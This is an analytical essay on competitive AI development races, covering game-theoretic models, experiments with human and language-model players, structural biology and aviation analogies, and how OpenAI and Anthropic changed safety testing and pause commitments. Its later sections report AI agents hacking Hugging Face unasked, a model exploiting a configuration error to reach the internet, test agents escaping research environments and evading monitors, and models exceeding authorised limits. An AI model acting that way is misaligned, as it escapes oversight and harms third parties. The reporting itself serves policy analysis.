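A competitor that knows it is behind may stay careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, a weak laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The same is true of a stronger laggard if the two sides are only moderately hostile.

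The results about information differ mainly because the competitors can do different things with it. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its level of safety once. It can use information to judge whether a gamble is worthwhile, but it can't respond if its rival becomes less careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other all the time, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, and write that information has a different role where agreements are possible, because states can then make their behaviour depend on what others do.

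So openness should help most when developers already have some arrangement to protect, and it may do harm if it reveals a close race when they have no such arrangement. The effect may also depend on what they reveal. An evaluator could confirm that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its latest model is. That would support the threat that holds both sides to the pace, while giving a rival less reason to risk a rush to finish first. Neither paper models this limited disclosure, and competitors might not accept an evaluator's word without seeing more.

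Races also tend to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939–1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on several sides were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. If AI development follows the same course, publishing capabilities without any agreement would be fairly safe early on but grow more dangerous as developers approached a decisive system.

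### How the length of the race changes the case for regulation

A long contest leaves more time for careless developers to be caught, and makes the final prize matter less than the income earned along the way. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine these effects in *To regulate or not* using evolutionary game theory, in which participants tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than calculate an equilibrium.

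In this model, developers compete in pairs over a number of rounds. Safe developers pay a cost in each round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe ones pay nothing and advance at a higher speed *s*. In each round the two share the income from their current products, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*. It also risks being detected in each round and losing that round's earnings. Some developers are always safe and some always unsafe. Others start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

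In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two developers share it whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair finishes *s* times sooner. If *p* is the risk of disaster, being unsafe is therefore better for the pair when *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. With *s* = 1.5, that means a risk below 33%.

What developers copy is a different matter, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Imagine that a developer meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. A safe developer gets half the prize from the safe rival and nothing from the unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of the prize from the safe rival and half from the unsafe one, so three times as much in total, and *s* times sooner. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. This again gives three zones:

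| Risk of disaster in a short race | Better for the developers as a group | What they end up doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only when the risk falls in the middle zone. In the top zone, developers are careful anyway, and in the bottom zone, regulation would hold back innovation that is worth the risk. With more than two competitors, the middle zone grows and the top zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins.

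In a long race, the conclusion can reverse. Income from each round matters more because the prize is so distant, and unsafe developers lose that income if they are caught. Suppose each round brings in 4, safety costs 1 per round and unsafe developers have a 50% chance of being caught. Under Han and colleagues' payoffs, always being safe then beats always being unsafe at any level of risk, even zero. But if the risk were below 33%, the developers as a group would earn more by being unsafe. Below that level they are more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging faster, riskier innovation.

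These recommendations depend on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the main model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. An extension spreads the harm among the competitors but still leaves out everyone else. If most of the harm fell on the public, a 30% risk of disaster would not be acceptable merely because it suited the developers, and regulation would help at much lower risks. The more useful lesson is probably that monitoring works better in long races, where losing a year of customers matters to a developer, than in short races for an enormous prize, where the same penalty is hardly noticeable.

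Who competes with whom may also affect safety. In the original model, every developer is equally likely to face every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks. When each developer competes only with its four neighbours on a grid, little changes. When a few developers have many competitors and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes less common for almost all combinations of risk and speed, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected firms. This could apply to the thousands of companies that build AI products, but it is less relevant to the few frontier developers, nearly all of which compete with one another.

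### What customers reward

Detection in these models represents the pressure companies face from customers who leave when products cause them trouble. Tsoy's model of a supply chain shows how strong this pressure can be, using the example of travel agencies whose chatbots run on one provider's language model. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. An agency can reduce such accidents by training its chatbot on additional safety data, or by paying the provider to make the underlying model safer.

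An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more. It takes some of those sales from competitors, which is a gain for the agency but only a transfer for the industry as a whole. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

The size of the effect depends on how many firms there are and how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5, his formulas imply that a firm with one competitor gains 1.33 times as much from cutting its own accident costs as the industry does. With four competitors, it gains 2.33 times as much. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, each firm's chatbot gets about 15% more safety training than would be best for the industry with one competitor, and about 53% more with four.

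However, companies can invest more in safety than industry profit requires and still invest too little. A safer chatbot also benefits travellers through lower prices. When Tsoy adds consumers' gains to the companies' profits, the ideal amount of safety training rises, and the five companies in the example fall about 3% short of it. This calculation doesn't even count the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

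More competition can also reduce safety investment. With five firms instead of two, each sells less, so it has less to gain from a safer chatbot. In the example, each firm's chatbot gets about 17% less safety training than it would with two firms, as long as the firms still do some of that training themselves. Competition still leads firms to do more safety training than suits the industry, but the level that suits the industry falls as the number of firms grows.

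The provider has a weaker incentive because it profits from safety only through higher fees, which it has to negotiate. If both sides have equal bargaining power, a provider that charges a flat subscription gets 50 cents of each dollar that its safety work is worth to the agencies. If it charges for each unit of text instead, it gets only about 43 cents in the five-firm example. The agencies would sometimes be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for a benefit that its competitors would share. In those cases, a moderate minimum standard for the provider's model can raise both safety and the industry's profit, though a standard that is too strict might drive the provider out of the market.

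Tsoy states that his model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers ordinary faults that occur often enough for companies to measure them and reduce them with more data. It also has only one provider for the most part, so it can't show what happens when several frontier developers race each other.

### Visible faults and rare disasters

Customers can punish ordinary faults because they see them quickly. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake in one conversation in a thousand, a business that handles 10,000 conversations a day will see about ten on the first day and can compare two suppliers within a week.

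Suppose that one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and another has a 4% chance. There is a 78% chance that neither will cause one in the next five years, in which case customers would have no record of disasters to tell the two apart. They could still learn something from near misses and test results if the developers disclosed them.

Better information would solve only part of the problem. A customer who switches to a more careful developer gets a safer chatbot, but would still be hurt if a careless developer caused a catastrophe that affected everyone. Each customer's choice barely changes the risk of such a catastrophe, so even a customer who knows which developer is safer has little selfish reason to pay more or accept a weaker model.

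Customers can make developers careful about faults that are frequent, visible and harmful to the buyer. For a rare disaster that would affect everyone, developers that care only about profit have to be restrained by the fear of losing their own business, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this works only when the risk is very high. Neither customers nor this fear will protect the public from serious risks that are too small to frighten a developer.

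### The race to the top

Some developers think they can change these incentives by example. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried from the start to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top. If customers prefer the safer product, or researchers prefer to work for the more careful company, rivals have to copy its practices to keep up. Governments can also require a practice more easily once one company has shown that it is affordable. Amodei thinks that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states.

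The models give the argument some support. When one developer shares safety research, the threshold rises for all of them, and faster safety progress makes pacing attractive at lower levels of risk. A developer that finds a cheaper way to test its models also reduces what its rivals lose by being careful.

The main objection is that a company must be at the frontier to set an example there. It has to build models about as capable as anyone's, sell them to pay for the next ones, and attract investors who expect growth, all of which adds a strong competitor to the capability race. Rivals that lose customers to the careful company may copy its safety practices, but they may also try to release a better model sooner. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, spreading the same resources over more firms makes the industry favour speed over safety. In Han and colleagues' model, when races are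 short, more competitors make regulation necessary over a wider range of risks. Neither model includes a firm whose practices others copy for their own sake, so they show how the harm could arise but not whether it outweighs the good.

A defender could reply that the other developers would have raced just as fast without Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's entry did little to speed up the race, and any safety practice that spread from it was a gain. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. It would help to know whether rivals shortened their schedules in response to Anthropic's releases, and whether they adopted its demanding practices or only the easy ones.

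Customers and recruits can reward only the safety they can see, so competition for their approval should spread practices such as publishing test results or refusing obviously harmful requests. It gives companies much less reason to follow a competitor in delaying a release for months or doing expensive work on dangers that haven't yet appeared. A race to the top could therefore improve ordinary product safety while the most capable systems kept improving faster than anyone's ability to control them.

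Amodei has concluded that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough without pacing. One of his reasons is that the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets no one had asked them to attack. The other is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which he writes is starting to happen at Anthropic as well as at other companies. By his own account, then, Anthropic set out to start a race to the top but is also contributing to the acceleration. He still presents pacing as a way to encourage such a race, but part of his plan requires the whole industry to coordinate, which one company can't bring about by example alone.

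## Evidence from experiments and from other fields

Theoretical race games describe how competitors behave if they calculate their interests or copy whoever earns most. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play such a game. The data supported none of the hypotheses they had registered in advance. They had expected people to play more safely when they stood to lose more from taking risks, and expected people's general taste for risk to predict how they played. The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses, which they ran after these tests had failed.

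### A race between human players

Participants played online in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average game lasted nine rounds. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

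Only winners and tied players risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

These rules make a little risk-taking very attractive because, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead wins the prize. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 units when the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 when it is 90%. The maximum risk matters much more to players who always choose Unsafe. Two such players can expect 27 units each at 60% and only 7 at 90%.

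From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this comparison in advance. After seeing the first results, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.049 against each of the other groups, after correcting for multiple comparisons), and it is not significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The groups also played on different dates and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. So the experiment provides only weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk.

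### Rivals' moves and falling behind

The exploratory analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. It estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe varied with what had happened earlier in the race. The most detailed version gives these results:

| | Coefficient | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.048 |
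| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player's own last move was Unsafe | +0.466 | 0.011 |

The first coefficient applies to players whose own last move was Safe and who were roughly level with their rival. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The second coefficient applies when both players' last moves were Safe. Being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

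The result about rivals' moves is the more robust of the two. It is significant in every version of the main analysis that includes it, although its coefficient in the preregistered statistical model is only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The effect is not significant in the registered model (*p* = 0.064), or in the main analysis without each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). It also reverses for players whose own last move was Unsafe, among whom being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170). One possible reason is that players can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so the leaders include many people inclined to take risks anyway. This could hide a real fear of falling behind, but the data can't show whether it does.

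Fernández Domingos and Han say that their estimates are associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next. A rival's last move may be a response to the player's earlier moves. An experiment in which a computer picked the rival's moves at random would isolate the effect better.

A more basic limit is that the experiment never varied the amount of competition. Every participant had one rival and could win the same prize, so the results can't show how much more cautious people would have been without a rival. They might have chosen Unsafe nearly as often alone, because it paid more in every round. Measuring the effect of competition would require some participants to develop the technology alone or compete for a much smaller prize. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they didn't test whether that works. Their game also leaves out harm to others,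 since a setback hurts only the player who took the risk.

They also built an evolutionary model of the game, similar to Han and colleagues'. It can roughly reproduce the differences between the groups, but only if success has very little influence on which strategies spread. When players imitate success more strongly, the model predicts Unsafe play 98% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% of the time at 90%, which is very different from how people played.

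### The same race between language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Their choices in the first five rounds differed enormously:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
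| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

Some models also responded to risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54% over the same range, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%.

An algorithm that looked for common sequences of moves found eleven, all of which occurred among the people. Every race that Claude Opus 5 played fell into two of them. The 340 people unsurprisingly behaved in more varied ways than 60 runs of one model, but the difference means that a model can match people's average without playing like them. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but that the rival's last move, the best predictor of what people did next, did little to predict what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

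Attitudes to risk also had very different effects on people and models. People's willingness to take risks in a gambling task before the race had almost no correlation with how they played (−0.015). Models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when the prompt described the executive running their company as willing to take risks rather than averse to them.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. More capable models may do much better.

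Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so these races don't isolate the effect of having more competitors. The whole study is exploratory, and the variation between models is a good reason not to use any of them as a substitute for human participants.

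### What role-play can show

Role-playing exercises let participants do much more than choose between two buttons. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies trying to develop a radically transformative AI system. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games (almost 200 hours of play) between 2020 and 2024.

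In the games, the companies generally raced each other. They emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players frequently stole model weights or research secrets. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, and deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so many games had no single winner. Races still tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

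These patterns can't show how likely such outcomes are in reality. The designers built the game around race-like conditions, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and there was no version without a race for comparison. The results are also the facilitators' recollections, which an outside expert collected in structured interviews. Players also don't face the real consequences of neglecting safety, which for executives could include losing their companies or their lives.

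Role-play is better at finding weaknesses in a plan. If players keep finding ways to cheat on an agreement, its drafters learn what it has to monitor, even if they don't know how often real companies would try the same thing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that the facilitators came to see guarantees of each state's autonomy as critical to success, a condition that a model of two profit-seeking companies would leave out.

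### Rushing to publish protein structures

Some scientific fields offer better evidence about how competition affects real work. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Their projects are similar enough to compare, and the archive records when each team collected and uploaded its data. It also scores each structure on objective measures, such as how detailed the data are and how well the structure fits them. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these records to study how competition affects research quality.

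They couldn't observe how much competition each team expected, so they first estimated how attractive each project was. They predicted how often other papers would cite the structure, using facts that scientists knew in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from and how many papers had already discussed it. They call this prediction the project's potential. They counted a project as a race if a second team had already uploaded its own version of the structure when the first team's became public.

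Comparing projects near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th), they found that high-potential projects

- were about 10% likely to be races, compared with 6% for low-potential ones,
- took about two and a half months less between collecting the data and uploading the structure, or 11% less time,
- scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

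So the proteins that scientists considered most important received the least careful work. The difficulty of studying these proteins seems to explain little of the gap in quality, which shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the molecule, a strong predictor of quality. A gap of about 0.5 standard deviations also remains between projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing prominent projects does not seem to explain all of it. The difference in speed is no longer significant in that comparison.

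Hill and Stein's most useful comparison is with structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. The consortia publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, and have less reason to care about being first. Their work is faster and better on average, but their proteins are also simpler, so Hill and Stein compare how each group's work changes as a protein's potential rises. Quality fell less steeply in the consortia, which spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. If difficulty alone explained the results, the consortia should have shown the same pattern as other scientists.

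However, the consortia care less about publishing in general, as well as about rivals, and a scientist with no competitors might also hurry to publish an important result. Hill and Stein address this with a survey experiment in several fields, in which they randomly varied how much competition researchers believed they faced. Researchers who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. A survey measures only what people say they would do, but together with the archive it is good evidence that competition causes some of the rushing.

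In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein find that races to publish first are not winner-take-all. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, reports that second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and that their papers received 21% fewer citations. The winner therefore gets about 56% of the citations to the two papers. Choi and colleagues' model of two companies implies that even a modest advantage can make competitors rush.

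Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by studying the same proteins again. This usually required a new experiment, which cost about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that since 1971 scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion improving structures that the first team could have done properly for less.

### Airlines and aircraft makers

Aviation is a more reassuring case. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) found little sign of a race to the bottom in the use of AI in aircraft. Manufacturers were slow to use machine learning in systems that could cause a crash. They have to convince a regulator that such a system is safe before it carries passengers, and it is hard to prove how a learned system will behave in every situation.

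Competition between airlines hasn't made flying more dangerous overall. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes but kept its safety rules, and accident rates continued to fall. They had already been falling as aircraft and training improved, though, and might have fallen faster without the competition.

Evidence about individual airlines suggests that financial pressure affects safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, especially among smaller airlines. Competition can lower profits, but so can a recession or expensive fuel, so her results are more directly about low profits than about competition. Bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

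The Boeing 737 MAX shows that regulation can fail under competitive pressure. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It also criticised the US regulator for delegating too much of the safety approval to Boeing employees.

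### What carries over to AI

Four features help to explain why competition did more damage in one field than in the other, and what to expect for AI:

| | Protein structures | Airliners | Ordinary AI faults | Catastrophic AI failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are faults visible? | Yes, the archive scores each structure | Crashes are, but their causes may be hidden until then | Often, once customers use the product | Perhaps only through tests and near misses |
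| Who bears the harm? | Scientists who use or repeat the work | Passengers and crew, then the companies | Mostly customers | Potentially everyone |
| Does a regulator set a floor? | No, though journals require the data | Yes, before an aircraft carries passengers | Sometimes, depending on the use | No US agency has to approve a model first |
| Can errors be corrected? | Yes, with a new experiment | Faults can, deaths can't | Usually, with an update | Perhaps not |

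Structural biology is the closer comparison for work in which being first brings prestige or customers. It suggests that making faults visible may not be enough, because the rewards for being first made teams rush even though other scientists could look up a structure's quality scores. Similarly, publishing safety test results might do little to slow a developer if customers and investors mainly reward the most capable model. The figure of 0.7 standard deviations can't be applied to AI, though, because nobody has a comparable scale for the safety of AI models. Catastrophic failures also can't be repaired the way a second team can fix poor work by studying a protein again. For example, a developer can't recall model weights that others have already copied.

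Aviation suggests that companies can compete hard and still be careful if they all have to meet the same standard. A manufacturer gains nothing by skipping a test that its aircraft must pass before it can carry passengers. Airlines and manufacturers also have their own reasons to be careful, because accidents destroy aircraft and drive away customers. AI developers have no equivalent standard for catastrophic risks, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had never bought their products.

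Copying aviation's rules would be difficult, because they are based on decades of experience with similar machines. Aircraft make millions of flights a year, and investigators can study each crash and many near misses. Catastrophic AI failures may be too rare to learn from like this, so regulators would have to rely on tests and smaller incidents. METR and Redwood Research's post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack resembles an accident investigation. But air crash investigators in the United States can legally require companies to hand over evidence, whereas outside investigators of AI incidents usually depend on the developer's cooperation.

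## What AI companies have done under competition

AI companies have shortened safety tests and weakened promises to pause. In 2026 they also stopped training runs, held back finished models and moved engineers to safety work. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies or from employees who talked to journalists.

### How to tell whether competition changed a decision

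A company that cuts a safety test while it has rivals hasn't necessarily cut the test because of them. Four kinds of evidence could connect the two:

- internal documents, or accounts from people involved, that give a rival as the reason,
- a written policy that lets the company change its safeguards in response to rivals,
- a decision that comes just before or after a rival's release,
- a comparison with a developer that faced the same decision under less pressure.

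The timing of a company's decision is weak evidence that it was responding to a rival, because rivals release models so often. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 notable models, by Stanford HAI's count. If they had picked their release dates at random, about four in five days of the year would have fallen within a week of a release, so most decisions by a fourth company could look like responses to a rival.

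Documents and first-hand accounts come closest to showing a motive, though an employee may have seen only part of a decision. A policy shows what a company is prepared to do, but the company may never do it. A comparison with a developer under less competitive pressure would be the most convincing, but frontier developers all compete with one another and differ in many other ways. Here, evidence that competition reduced caution is rated strong if at least two of these signs agree, moderate if there is one sign other than timing, and weak otherwise.

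A company's pause is evidence of caution under competition only if it put the company at a disadvantage that rivals could exploit. A pause after a public accident is weaker evidence than one that nothing forced.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

OpenAI has cut the time it allows for safety tests from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless and argued that OpenAI should be getting more careful. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that competitive pressure caused the change.

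OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. A spokesperson who was asked about the report a few days later cited the company's new safety framework.

The testers and OpenAI could both be right. Software can run a standard set of questions faster than people can without making the testing less careful, but it helps much less in finding dangers that no one has thought to test for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A tester with less than a week would probably have missed them.

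This is moderate evidence that competition reduced caution. People involved said competition was the reason, but they spoke anonymously, and no internal document has confirmed their account. OpenAI had fewer serious rivals at the time of GPT-4, but the comparison adds little because GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and a smaller update may need less new testing. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many hours testers spent on each model and how many serious faults were discovered only after release.

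### Policies that refer to rivals

The framework the spokesperson mentioned was a new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one requires. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. In the new version, OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

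OpenAI said it would make the adjustment only after confirming that the risk had really changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding a dangerous capability that people can already get elsewhere.

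If every developer adopted this clause, each would have to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to, so they could not undercut one another step by step as the teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the least careful developer could still lower the standard for everyone. Suppose two companies block 90% of misuse attempts, and a third releases an equally dangerous model that blocks 30%. Both careful companies could then drop to just above 30% if they judged that this added little to the overall risk.

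The clause is moderate evidence that competition affects OpenAI's safety rules. It doesn't show that OpenAI has released any model with weaker safeguards as a result.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A footnote in the 2024 version already allowed it to weaken those safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same capability without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

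A written rule and Anthropic's own explanation both refer to rivals, which is strong evidence that competition changed a safety commitment. It is weaker evidence that competition changed the company's conduct. Within nine months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic had paused some training and postponed a major training run.

In its filing for its share offering in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so that investors can't later claim that no one warned them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the whole industry does.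 However, Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

### Late and missing safety reports

Other developers have released models before telling the public how they tested them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

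These cases are weak evidence that competition reduced caution. A developer that publishes a safety report late may have rushed the release, but it may also have finished the tests and not yet written them up. No known document or first-hand account connects these delays to a particular rival. Calling a release experimental also lets a company reach customers early while putting off its safety report, which would be convenient even without competitors.

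California now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so failing to publish one is a legal problem as well as an embarrassment. But a company can meet the deadline with a report that reveals very little. thezvi suspects that companies could game a legal requirement for risk reports without much difficulty, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with the California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

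### Pauses after incidents

The clearest examples of caution come from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted the training of their most advanced models:

| | What came before | What stopped | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **OpenAI, August** | The Hugging Face attack | RL training of the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
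| **OpenAI, September** | A research model reached the internet | Training of the most capable models, for 11 days | Tests in which AI agents tried to escape |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Two incidents reported in July | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Other training |
| **Anthropic, November** | No incident, according to Amodei | Pre-training of the next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and product releases |

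Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. It comes after pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July and, as Fortune (2026) reported, four other services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for certain work, such as runs in which the models could execute code. In August it announced the two-week pause in RL training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported that its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer,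 while OpenAI used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors.

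OpenAI used the pause to find real weaknesses, so it was not purely symbolic. It is harder to judge whether 11 days was enough. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

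Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence of caution than a pause after an attack, because OpenAI found the problem in testing, before the public had the model. It is unclear how much the decision cost OpenAI, which had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and so still had a new product to sell.

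OpenAI says its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but hasn't published a figure. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have also said that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They cited this to show how hard such decisions are when a company doesn't know whether its rivals apply comparable standards. Their first-hand account shows that they were thinking about rivals, but not that OpenAI resumed earlier because of them. Both men were also arguing for shared standards at the time, which gave them a reason to stress the disadvantage of acting alone.

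Anthropic's first pause looks similar. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Anthropic announced the pause about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but the pause had probably begun before or at about the same time as OpenAI went public, since it lasted several weeks and was over by early September. Anthropic also had its own incidents to respond to, so the order of the announcements is weak evidence that it was copying OpenAI.

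### Delays that no incident forced

Anthropic has also delayed a model when it had no incident to explain. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the technology was new and it was unsure of the model's safety. This was in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared. The timing fits the argument that competition shortens delays, since holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race by then, but it fits equally well with Anthropic having finished its checks.

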